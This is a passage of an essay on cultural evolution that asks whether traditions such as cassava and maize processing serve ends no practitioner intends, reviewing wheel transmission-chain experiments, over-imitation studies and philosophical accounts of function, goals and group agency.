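Morin has raised the problem that people copy imperfectly, so small changes should quickly make any tradition unrecognisable unless something keeps it stable. Copying successful people can do this, but so can attraction towards a shared taste or an ending that everyone expects. Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that cultural adaptation does not require selection among competing variants, and that the best explanation may combine selection with attraction. In the case of cassava, people's tastes might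 pull the bread towards a certain sourness while people are also slightly more likely to copy healthier families.

Singh (2022) gives people's own judgement a larger part. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, he argues that people keep and pass on whatever seems to achieve their goals, a process he calls *subjective selection*. Parents try different songs on a crying baby and repeat the ones that seem to calm it, so lullabies all over the world end up soft and slow. The same process can preserve practices that don't work. In Song dynasty China, people used lizards in rain magic because lizards look like dragons, which they already associated with rain.

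Singh's best evidence against the power of unnoticed benefits is that many very useful practices did not spread. Washing hands and boiling water prevent a great deal of disease, but people have often failed to adopt them. He argues that their benefits are hard to judge because they are irregular and delayed. If copying healthy neighbours easily preserved hidden benefits, everyone else should have copied the families who boiled their water. These failures don't show that such copying never works, since boiling takes fuel and time, which a small advantage may not justify. But an assessment of unnoticed benefits should include them alongside the cases of maize and cassava.

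This creates a dilemma for the argument from tradition. People who can tell that a practice brings a benefit will probably keep it for that reason, with the end in mind. But if they can't tell, the benefit may have nothing to do with why they keep it. Copying successful people is the main way an unrecognized benefit could still keep a practice going, but the benefit must be large enough to visibly improve people's lives and not so obvious that anyone traces it to the practice.

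This description may fit only a fairly narrow range of benefits. It also excludes cases where people have a goal they cannot put into words. Singh cites decades of psychological research in which people pursue goals without being aware of them, so "I don't know, we have always done it" is weaker evidence than it sounds that a practitioner has no goal.

### Customs that do harm

A practice's harm can go unnoticed in the same way as its benefit. The Fore of the Papua New Guinea highlands used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning. This spread *kuru*, a fatal brain disease caused by a misfolded protein. In the late 1950s it killed about 200 people a year, most of them women and children. Victims fell ill years or even decades after a funeral, and the Fore generally blamed sorcerers. They gave up the custom under pressure from the Australian authorities and missionaries, not because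 they saw that families who avoided it did better.

Kuru had been killing people for only a few decades, a short time for selection to work, but bloodletting lasted much longer. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) compare three explanations for its success: it worked, prestigious physicians recommended it, or people everywhere find the idea attractive. They searched a large collection of anthropological reports and found that many unrelated cultures let blood, for different complaints and in different ways. One treatment is unlikely to work for so many complaints, and ancient Greek doctors cannot have inspired all of these cultures. Miton and colleagues conclude that something in human psychology makes bloodletting appealing, though respected healers within each culture may still have contributed to its success.

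A physician would have found it very hard to discover the harm. Suppose 80 percent of patients with a certain fever recover without treatment, and bleeding reduces this to 75 percent. A physician who bleeds 100 patients will see about 75 recover, and most will thank him. To detect the difference reliably, he would need to compare about 1,100 patients he had bled with 1,100 he had not.

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many harmful customs and criticised his colleagues for assuming that a long-lived tradition must be good for the people who follow it. One of his cases is the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, who believed that a ritual in which a woman had sex with many men made people fertile. The ritual probably left many women infertile. The Marind-anim wanted children very much and kidnapped them from neighbouring peoples, but they still kept the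 ritual.

Cases like these show why a list of successes is weak evidence. Suppose a thousand customs affect health by accident, and 2 percent happen to bring a large hidden benefit. An author could then fill a book with twenty remarkable examples, all of them flukes. Richerson and Boyd (2005) acknowledge a related problem in *Not By Genes Alone*. They write that the relative importance of the different processes in real cases is "scarcely known", and that they usually had to choose examples in which a single process seemed to dominate.

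A fairer test would start by listing every custom of one kind, such as all the food rules in twenty societies, before anyone knew which were helpful. Researchers would then measure what each rule does and count the harmful and useless ones too. The copying theory would have much stronger support if helpful rules were much more common than chance would produce, especially where people could not have noticed the benefit. The Fijian study was a step toward such a test because it included harmless foods, but it covered only one island.

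## Experiments on improvement without understanding

Nobody recorded how maize cooks or cassava growers arrived at their methods, but researchers can start a small tradition in a laboratory, measure how well it works as it passes from person to person, and test what each person understands. They usually use a *transmission chain*, in which one person works on a problem and hands the result to the next, who counts as a new generation.

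### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published a transmission-chain experiment that researchers have argued about ever since. They gave university students in Lille, France, a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre slope as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after each. Everyone except the first person in a chain also saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Students earned more money if their own wheels and the next student's wheels were fast.

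The wheel's speed depends on its *moment of inertia* and its *centre of mass*. Placing weights close to the hub lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Placing the top and downhill weights farther out moves the centre of mass away from the hub, which gives the wheel a better start. These effects conflict, because moving a weight outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin. In a later computer version, where each weight had 12 possible positions, the best design had the top weight in fifth position, the downhill weight in third, and the other two right next to the hub.

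Fourteen chains of five students took part in the basic version. On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students 145.7, out of a possible 154, which cut the time for a run from about 29 seconds to about 25. The researchers then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Half the pairs differed in their moment of inertia and half in their centre of mass. The first students got an average of 4.60 right and the fifth students 4.47, so the students' understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

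The students did not try designs at random, though. Most of their wheels had the centre of mass either at the hub or above it on the downhill side, where the best design has it. They apparently had useful hunches about balance, but these did not help them much with the questions.

The participants also knew their goal, since they all wanted a fast wheel and could see its speed. The experiment is therefore closer to the West Greenland kayak keel, whose benefit any hunter could notice, than to lime-cooked maize. It supports the claim that people can improve something without knowing why it works, but doesn't test whether they can improve something towards an end that none of them has in mind.

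### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on with their designs. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding still barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the questions than those in the other chains.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about only the moment of inertia, 17 got one about only the centre of mass, and 6 got one that covered both. The other 18 got a theory that mentioned neither.

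An incomplete theory narrowed what the next student tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one could do. Students who read about the centre of mass pushed the top and downhill weights far out and missed the advantage of a compact wheel. Compared with students who had no theory, each group did better on questions about the property it had read about and worse on questions about the other. A similar pattern appeared among students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced or only unbalanced wheels. The likely cause is therefore the limited range of wheels students saw, rather than the wording of the theories.

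With only two properties to learn about, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Derex and his colleagues expect incomplete theories to do more damage with something like a bow, where attention to one feature could distract the maker from many others. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also did not show that explanations are useless, since hardly any of the students received a good one. A Tukanoan mother who told her daughter that letting the cassava stand removes the last of the poison would be passing on a better theory than most of these students did.

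### A dispute about the test

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon, who believe that people improve tools largely by reasoning about them, noticed a possible flaw in the questions, which one of them describes in the blog post *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. For each pair of wheels, students could choose the first, the second or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often might have wrongly chosen "no difference" a third of the time.

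This makes the scores hard to interpret. A student who guessed among all three answers would average 3.3 out of 10, but one who ignored "no difference" and guessed between the other two would average 5, which is better than the students in Lille did. The flaw doesn't explain as well why the scores stayed flat. Even a student who wasted a third of their answers could have scored between 6 and 7, so an improvement could still have shown up.

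The Lyon team built a copy of the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the misleading answer, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that this time understanding rose over the generations along with speed.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of the experiment, with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg. In every chain, people passed on written theories. In a third of the chains, the researchers also asked people to explain their reasoning aloud, and in another third, people passed on their two best designs instead of their last two. The wheels got faster in all the chains, and neither change made much difference.

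The Gothenburg team measured understanding in two ways and got different results. Scores on the ten pairs of wheels, now without the "no difference" option, rose only slightly and were not clearly related to the speed of a person's wheels. But the written theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, improved from the first generation to the fourth, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was unsuitable because participants practise building wheels but then have to compare pictures of them.

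The criticism is fair, but the theories are also a doubtful measure of understanding. Each person had read the previous person's theory and could repeat the good parts without understanding them. Theories and wheels both improved along the chain, so they would tend to be correlated even if neither affected the other. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, probably because people knew nobody would read them, which suggests that the grades partly reflect effort.

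Högberg and colleagues also argue more broadly that the task measures behaviour rather than cognition. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and often did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. They had all learned some physics at school. A prehistoric bow maker would have handled wood and sinew since childhood and depended on the result for food. These are good reasons not to treat an experiment with five students and a wheel as a model of human prehistory. They are equally good reasons not to use it to show that toolmaking requires reasoning, since a wheel's speed is poor evidence of what its maker was thinking.

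Even if understanding does rise with speed, it may be a result of the improvement rather than a cause, since people who inherit fast wheels can learn from good designs. To test whether understanding leads to better designs, researchers need to vary how much there is to understand and see how the designs change.

### A task with nothing to understand

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex report two online experiments with 900 people altogether. Some participants adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others saw only four sliders, with the same payoffs as the matching wheel settings, and were not told about a wheel. A third group used the same sliders, but the researchers shuffled the payoffs among all 20,736 possible settings. Finding one good setting then gave no clue to where the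 others were, so this group could learn nothing general about how the sliders worked.

Each experiment had 30 chains of five people in each condition. Participants could earn up to 40 pence per attempt. The average payoff rose from one generation to the next in every condition:

| Condition | Rise per generation, first experiment | Rise per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.2p | 0.7p |
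| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.6p | 1.0p |
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.3p | 1.0p |

People can make progress with the shuffled sliders by trying settings at random and keeping the best. Suppose one setting in ten works better than the best one a participant has inherited. Three random attempts find a better setting 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). The participant can then use the last two attempts to re-enter whichever setting has worked best, so that the next person inherits it. Progress slows as the inherited settings get better. If only one setting in twenty is an improvement, three attempts find one 14 percent of the time.

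People still did better when there was something to understand. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed the wheel's payoffs earned about 11 pence more per attempt than people whose payoffs were shuffled. Some of this difference was luck, because beginners tended to set all four sliders to the same position. A wheel with equal weights in equal positions always rolls, so these settings paid well above average unless the payoffs were shuffled.

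Saral and colleagues removed this head start in the second experiment by making one weight heavier and rewarding the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. People with the wheel's payoffs now earned about 4 pence more than people with shuffled ones, roughly what the shuffled chains gained in four generations. Most of the advantage came in the first three generations. After that, people trying to improve their designs often produced wheels that would not roll and earned nothing. In the first experiment, changing the best designs was less risky and the advantage lasted, so causal reasoning can help beyond the first few generations. It seems to help most while a rough idea of the right direction is enough.

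The shuffled condition is the best evidence so far that a technique can improve without anyone learning how it works. But its participants were still reasoning, since they knew that they wanted more money, that the same setting would always pay the same, and that the next person would inherit their last two settings. They could also compare two numbers and keep the higher one, while cooks have no such number for the long-term safety of their bread.

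An experiment closer to the argument from tradition would hide the goal from the participants. Researchers could ask people to make the wheel look attractive, secretly pay them for its speed, and let newcomers see what several earlier participants had built and earned. If newcomers copied the highest earners and the wheels got faster, although nobody guessed that speed mattered, the participants would have improved the wheel toward a goal that none of them had in mind. The researchers would know what the payments were for, but they would stand in for an environment in which some practices happen to keep people healthier.

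### Is there a special kind of reasoning about tools?

Osiurak's group explains the improvement of the wheels by *technical reasoning*, the ability to think without words about the physical properties of objects and to apply what one learns to new objects. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports another wheel experiment, in which participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. Their wheels and their understanding still improved, and their designs became more alike over the generations. The researchers take this as a sign that people reconstruct a good design by reasoning, much as Sperber and Morin think people reconstruct traditions. But any search that keeps faster wheels will tend to reach similar designs, because few designs are very fast.

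*Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, by Osiurak, Claidière and Federico, goes further and argues that people need causal understanding even to copy what someone else does with a tool. If so, an experiment can't set copying against reasoning, because copying already includes some reasoning. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports related evidence from brain scans, in which areas associated with technical reasoning become active when people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. This suggests that observers are thinking about how the tool works, but it does not show that they need to do so in order to copy.

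The psychologist Cecilia Heyes finds the argument promising but its central term, "technical reasoning", unclear. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, she asks whether it is ordinary reasoning about physical things or a distinct way of thinking. If it is ordinary reasoning, the experiments show only that people in modern Western societies use their general intelligence when they handle tools. If it is distinct, it might have evolved alongside tools, but Osiurak and his co-authors have not shown that it is distinct. She argues that brain scans can't settle this, since a specialised brain area may carry out a general process.

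The slider experiments support the simpler answer. People who could watch the wheel roll did no better than people who weren't told about a wheel, when the payoffs were the same. The first designs of people who knew about the wheel were more often off-balance in the right direction, but people with plain sliders had caught up by the end. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that their task involved only adjusting an existing device. Knowledge of physical objects may matter more to someone inventing a new device or adapting a tool to a new use.

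Heyes is equally critical of the opposing tradition of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, which she calls the California school. In this tradition, copying means seeing an action and producing a matching one. This leaves out what goes on in the learner's mind, so someone who repeats a movement by rote and someone who understands its purpose both count as copying. To show that people copy without understanding, researchers will have to distinguish the two.

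### Bow makers in Tanzania

Students using an unfamiliar wheel may not have had time to learn how it works. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied Hadza people in northern Tanzania who had made bows for most of their lives. The Hadza get most of their meat by hunting with bows. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, more than 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own at about age three.

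A bow is much harder to improve than the wheel, because a change that improves one feature often makes another worse. Adjusting the string to speed up the arrow, for example, may make the bow vibrate more. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked how small changes, such as making the bow harder to draw or increasing the distance between the string and the inside of the bow, would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the bow. They then compared the answers with experiments and engineering research on bows.

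The bow makers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did not understand the mechanics noticeably better than younger ones, and the researchers found no statistical evidence that a few experts knew much more than everybody else. So the tradition does not seem to depend on a few people who know its reasons.

The interviews may miss practical knowledge, since a man may be able to feel that a bow is wrong and know how to fix it without being able to say what would happen if he changed only one measurement. They also can't rule out that earlier bow makers understood something their descendants have forgotten. And the Hadza know what a bow is for, so, like the students in Lille, they are not an example of people without the relevant goal.

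*Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the Hadza research, takes it to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without "complete causal understanding". The evidence supports this qualified claim well, since the Hadza make excellent bows with partial knowledge, and people with shuffled sliders improved their payoffs without knowing any mechanism. But none of this research shows that a complex tool could evolve among people who did not reason about it. The Hadza understood several of the trade-offs, and Harris told ASU News that some key features of their bows and arrows were more likely to depend on causal knowledge. He does not regard the two theories as mutually exclusive.

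### Copying steps that do nothing

People who only partly understand a procedure may drop a step that matters. The human habit of copying even visibly useless steps, which psychologists call *over-imitation*, could prevent this. Research on it began with *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), a study of 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and of children aged three and four. An adult removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a stick into the hole underneath, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to get a reward out. Only the steps at the front were necessary, because a barrier inside the box stopped the stick from reaching the reward from above.

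The chimpanzees copied both parts when the box was opaque. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hit the barrier, they mostly skipped the first part. It is sensible to copy everything when you can't tell what matters, and to leave out whatever plainly does nothing. The children copied the useless actions on both boxes.

*The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) argues that children come to believe that whatever an adult deliberately does to an object is part of how the object works. Lyons and colleagues first trained children aged three to five to spot silly actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied useless steps on new objects, even when they were in a hurry or an adult had told them to do only what was necessary.

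Other psychologists think the children copy for social reasons. A child may want to get on with the adult, or may think that people ought to open the box this way. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) set out the second view alongside the causal one. On this view, the child regards leaving out a step as a mistake, whoever does it.

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* gives good evidence against the causal explanation. The children dealt with familiar objects, so they had little reason to be confused about how these worked. Even so, 62 percent copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more often than younger ones. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than those who had not. A child who copies an action but thinks it silly probably does not believe that it makes the object work.

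Social motives can't easily explain everything either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults copied useless actions even when they did not know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied. They had nobody to please, though they might still have been following what they took to be a rule. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* combines the explanations. Children in that experiment copied nice and nasty people equally at first, but preferred the nice person's method once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. Culture also makes a difference. Heyes cites research in which children in Vanuatu copied more faithfully than children in the United States.

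In one explanation, the child's immediate aim is to get the reward, but the child is wrong about how to get it; in the other, the aim is to do things properly. Under either explanation, a learner could preserve a step such as the Tukanoans' two-day wait without knowing that it removes cyanide.

But over-imitation would preserve useless steps as well as useful ones, so it can't explain why a tradition improves. It may also be too unreliable to protect a small hidden benefit. In the copying model, a helpful practice could die out if it lost 2 percent of its followers in each round. In the experiment with familiar objects, 38 percent of the children never copied an unnecessary action. The comparison is rough, because those actions were obviously silly and the children had no elders to correct them over the years. But a tradition that depends on an apparently pointless step probably needs something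 more than children's readiness to copy, such as adults who insist on the step or a better-tasting loaf at the end.

### What adults teach

Adults who teach a procedure can insist on every step and also explain its purpose. Garfield and Lew-Levy, in *Teaching is associated with the transmission of opaque culture and leadership* (2025), examined what hunter-gatherers teach and what they leave children to pick up. They analysed 277 ethnographic descriptions of learning from 23 societies with little inequality.

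They use "opaque culture" to mean values, beliefs and social norms that children can't easily work out by watching. For example, a boy who watches people share meat may not be able to tell who owes what to whom. This differs from causal opacity, where he can watch every step of making a bow and still not know why it shoots well.

Ethnographers were much more likely to describe teaching when children were learning values or kinship rules than when they were learning practical skills. The odds were about seven times those for getting food and six times those for making things, though both estimates are imprecise. The teachers were usually adults, often community leaders, and they taught older children more than very young ones. Children learned practical skills both with and without teaching, and passages about food processing were among those less likely to mention teaching.

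The Mbendjele BaYaka of the Congo Basin have a set of moral rules called *ekila*, which includes food taboos. Small children notice what their parents refuse to eat and overhear remarks about it. When the children are older and more curious, adults explain the rules to them and initiate them.

If this pattern is common, it may help explain why people can often give a reason for a food taboo, as many women in Fiji and southern India did, but can less often give one for a step in a recipe. A girl who learns to make bread by helping her mother may never hear the reason for each step, because she can learn the steps without knowing the reasons.

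This is only a suggestion, because the Fijian and Indian women mostly live in farming villages, and Garfield and Lew-Levy warn against applying their results beyond egalitarian hunter-gatherers. Visiting ethnographers may also have noticed public lessons more readily than quiet observation, and adults may teach a rule without giving the reason.

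## Having a function and having a goal

The argument from tradition rests on three assumptions about the Tukanoans' two-day wait: letting the cassava stand protects families from chronic cyanide poisoning, this protection is part of why the custom has lasted, and every woman who waits does so for the taste of the bread. Even if researchers confirmed all three, we could not conclude that goal-like behaviour can exist without a represented goal until we knew what it takes to have a goal and whether anything besides the women could have one.

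### What makes an effect a function

The two-day wait removes cyanide, sours the bread and occupies a container. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) explains that much of the philosophical work on which effects count as functions refines an idea Larry Wright published in 1973. Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping.

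In 1976 Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample. A scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The leak continues because it has knocked out the only person who would have stopped it. Wright's account therefore implies that the leak's function is to knock him out, which hardly anyone would accept.

Ruth Millikan's theory, set out in a 1984 book, avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. In the short version given in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989), an item has a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier items that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had it. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function. A brand-new invention can instead get its function from the inventor's intention. Millikan's definition covers customs as well as organs, tools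 and words. Philosophers often call functions of this kind *selected effects*.

In the standard formulation that David Buller discusses, a trait has a function only if it was selected "over alternative items" because of its effect. If Tukanoan women have all waited two days ever since someone invented the bread, nobody ever skipped the wait and did worse, so the wait cannot have been selected over an alternative because of its effect on cyanide. The second premise of the argument, that serving the end helps explain why the practice persists, is therefore partly a claim about people who lived long ago and did things differently, and no record of them exists.

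Because functions depend on history, two identical practices can have different functions. If a village began letting its cassava stand last year because somebody there liked sour bread, the wait would remove as much cyanide as the Tukanoans' does, but removing cyanide would not be its function. Millikan accepts this even in the extreme case of an exact double of you, formed by accident from stray molecules. The double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function. She compares the case to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't.

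A function can also outlast its effect. A broken can opener is still for opening cans. If the Tukanoans switched to cassava that contained no cyanide but kept waiting, the wait could keep its function of removing cyanide for some time.

Robert Cummins uses the word "function" for what a part contributes to something the whole system can do. Millikan points out in *Biofunctions* that, in this sense, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although that is not their purpose. Researchers who measure cyanide at each stage of breadmaking can discover this kind of function. They learn how the procedure makes bread safe, which is the argument's first premise, but not why anyone still follows it.

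A selected effect need not benefit anyone. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes, explains that for Millikan the purpose of a copied idea is whatever gets it copied, and that people may not know what this is. The notes suggest astrology as an awkward case. Yi divination is similar. If people keep consulting diviners because the answers seem right, then seeming right is a function of divination even if the answers are useless.

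### Reasons that nobody had

The larva of the caddis fly builds a sieve that catches food in running water. The sieve looks much like a lobster trap, and both designs have good reasons behind them. In *Darwin's “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that trap makers have understood most of the reasons for their design, whereas the reasons for the larva's design are "not represented anywhere". He calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*. They explain why a design works and why it spread, although nobody ever had them in mind.

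Another of his examples is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest, pushes out the host's eggs, and so gets all the food. The chick benefits without understanding why. Dennett compares such *competence without comprehension* to Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Until then, computers were people, many with mathematics degrees, but Turing saw that they did not need to understand the sums.

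Dennett thinks human culture works partly this way. Trap makers may have found some features of the lobster trap by blind trial and error, and language lets people pass on recipes they only half understand. A girl who hears "leave it for two days" can repeat those words exactly to her daughter. If people learned the recipe only by watching, the two days might gradually become one and a half.

He also thinks that comprehension comes in degrees, and that there is no principled point at which a child begins to understand numbers. A woman who believes that the wait "gets the last of the poison out" understands part of the reason for it, though she knows no chemistry. The third premise, that no practitioner represents the end as the reason for the practice, is all or nothing, but practitioners often understand the reason in part.

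The argument from tradition is also unnecessary if its only point is that goal-like behaviour can exist without a represented goal, since the caddis larva already shows this. Traditions are more interesting than the larva because the people who follow them have goals, talk about them and choose how to pursue them. If the argument works, even intelligent planners can reliably produce a result that is not among their aims, and this is the claim that might carry over to language models.

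In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) make a related distinction about individual minds. They argue that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and do not try to maximise their fitness, roughly the number of descendants they and their relatives leave. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, they would ask what taste for salt people evolved when salt was harder to get, not how salting her eggs increases her fitness. They accept that some mental mechanisms pursue goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they are sure that none pursues fitness itself, and they doubt that any computational system could. One likely reason is that Susan can taste whether her eggs are salty but cannot tell how eating them will affect her number of descendants.

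In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) add that organisms behave adaptively only as far as present conditions resemble past ones. A taste for salt, for example, does not go away when salt becomes cheap. This suggests that we can tell whether someone is pursuing an end or carrying out a routine that used to serve it by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts.

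### A test for a represented goal

A represented goal is an inner state defined by its role in guiding someone's choice of means to an end. It need not be a conscious thought or a sentence in the head, but it should show in behaviour. Someone with the goal tries other means when the usual ones fail, and stops if the end is already secure.

A thermostat passes half of this test. Its setting specifies a temperature, its sensor measures the room's temperature, and it turns the boiler off once the room is warm enough. But if the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, whereas a cold person would put on a jumper, light a fire or go next door. The thermostat controls only one switch, so it has hardly any choice of means and at most a very simple kind of goal.

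If an egg rolled back, the cuckoo chick could push it again, but it would be repeating the same action rather than trying a different one. To test whether the chick pushes eggs out to get more food, researchers could give it all it can eat and leave the eggs within reach. If it still pushed them out, getting more food would probably not be its goal, though emptying the nest might be.

If a Tukanoan cook were given roots that contain no cyanide and still let the mixture stand for two days, it would seem that removing poison was never her reason for waiting.

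That conclusion would be premature, because the cook may not believe that the roots are harmless. A careful cook who distrusted a stranger's cassava would wait because she was worried about poison. Millikan (1995) writes in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that any theory of representation has to explain how misrepresentation can occur. A thermostat, for example, will turn off the heating in a freezing room if someone holds a candle under its sensor. Tests also have to allow for misrepresentation, because people act on what they believe. The researchers therefore have to convince the cook that the roots are harmless, as well as give her harmless roots.

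The cook may also have several reasons. To separate them, researchers could sometimes sour the dough for her in another way, so that she no longer needs the wait for the taste. (They would have to keep anyone from eating the bread made from toxic roots.) Assuming that she believes what they tell her, her choices should depend on her reasons as follows:

| Why she waits | Harmless roots, dough not sour | Toxic roots, dough already sour | Harmless roots, dough already sour |
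|---|---|---|---|
| To remove poison | Stops waiting | Waits | Stops waiting |
| To make sour bread | Waits | Stops waiting | Stops waiting |
| For both reasons | Waits | Waits | Stops waiting |
| To do it the proper way | Waits | Waits | Waits |

If a cook waits even when the roots are harmless, poison is not her only reason for waiting, but it may still be one of her reasons.

The adjustments people already make sometimes show what their goal is. Maize cooks who use less lime for fresh grain and more for old grain are responding to the toughness of the hulls. Researchers could check whether these cooks also treat the maize more carefully when beans run short, since beans, like the lime treatment, help prevent pellagra. If they do, they may be trying to protect their family's health as well as make good dough.

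The test can miss a real goal or suggest one that isn't there. Most people who wanted light have at some point flicked a switch during a power cut, and some people don't try a second method because they don't know one. A cook could also seem to pursue soft kernels when she is only following two memorised rules, one for fresh grain and one for old. A single response is weak evidence, so researchers should try many different situations, including some that none of her learned rules would cover.

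### The missing link between goal and step

People who follow traditions do seem to have goals. A Tukanoan mother surely wants her children to be healthy, and many Fijian women refuse moray eel because they want to protect their babies.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's notion of a *primary reason* helps to explain what might be missing. A primary reason is a belief and a desire that together make sense of an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. The mother wants her children to be healthy, but if she does not believe that the wait does anything for their health, that desire does not explain why she waits.

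The third premise should be that no practitioner takes the step because she believes it serves the end. The conclusion then also narrows, to the claim that a step can reliably serve an end even though nobody takes it for that purpose.

A cook's belief about her recipe might be very general, like that of a grandmother who cooks maize with lime because people get sick without it. If she follows every step because she trusts the recipe to keep people well, she is doing each one, including any waiting, for the sake of her family's health, even if she does not know what any of the steps does.

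Payoff-biased copying makes the problem worse, because it was supposed to support the second premise but makes the third one false. In the earlier model of a village, sick people copied the habits of healthy ones. The obvious reason for a sick man to do this is that he wants to get well, and copying them is his means to that end. Soaking his roots for longer is one of the habits he copies, so he does it for his health, even though he could not say which of his new habits helps.

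The argument can still hold if people copy for other reasons. Illness makes families poorer, so a man who copied the richest household to become rich would also be slightly more likely to pick up long soaking. A girl might imitate a respected old woman to gain the same respect. Families who keep the custom might also have more children who survive, and teach it to them. In all these cases, a health benefit could help the custom spread even though nobody was seeking health.

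But each of these processes is likely to be weaker or slower than copying people who are visibly healthy. Health is only one of many things that make people rich or respected, and differences in family size take generations to have much effect. So a hidden benefit does the least to keep a custom going in the cases that fit the argument best.

### Could the group have the goal?

The group might have a goal even if no practitioner does. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of group agents in a 2011 book, and *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their conditions for agency. An agent needs states that represent the world (such as beliefs), states that motivate it (such as desires), and a capacity to process them. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments and churches can meet these conditions.

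List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group cannot generally settle a question by looking only at what its members think about that question. If so, a group's goals need not be the ones most of its members share. For example, three elders might be deciding whether pregnant women should avoid a certain fish. They agree to forbid it only if it is often poisonous, the poison reaches the baby, and the women have enough else to eat.

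| | Often poisonous? | Reaches the baby? | Enough other food? | Forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First elder | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second elder | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third elder | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council members vote on the three questions and act on the answers, they will forbid the fish, although every member thinks they shouldn't. The council then has a complete case for the taboo that none of its members accepts. List and Pettit do not find this mysterious, because the group's judgements still depend entirely on its members' judgements taken together.

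A researcher who interviewed the elders one at a time could therefore conclude that nobody represented the taboo's purpose, even though the council did. But to be an agent, a group needs some procedure for combining what its members think. Women who bake bread in separate houses have none, and the Fijian women learned their taboos from relatives and respected elders rather than from a council's rulings. A Balinese subak, which meets to agree on planting dates, is a much better candidate for a group agent, but its individual farmers already know about the pests and the water.

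### Could the tradition have it?

None of the people in the tradition aim at safe bread, but this doesn't show that the tradition itself has no such aim. No cell in Antoni Gaudí's brain had a plan for the Sagrada Família, his church in Barcelona, yet Gaudí did. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* discusses Dennett's comparison of this church with a termite castle that looks strikingly like it. Dennett points out that Gaudí thought out the church in advance, while no termite planned the castle. But he also compares the brain to a termite colony. If that comparison is right, parts that plan nothing can add up to something that plans, and a tradition might conceivably be another example.

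The test gives some reason to think it isn't. Suppose all the Tukanoans' roots became harmless overnight. A cook who believed the news and had been waiting only to remove poison could stop that day, but the tradition would change only as some people dropped the wait and others copied them. Even if dropping it were as clearly advantageous as long soaking was in the village model, the change would take centuries. If dropping it brought no advantage, the wait could continue indefinitely.

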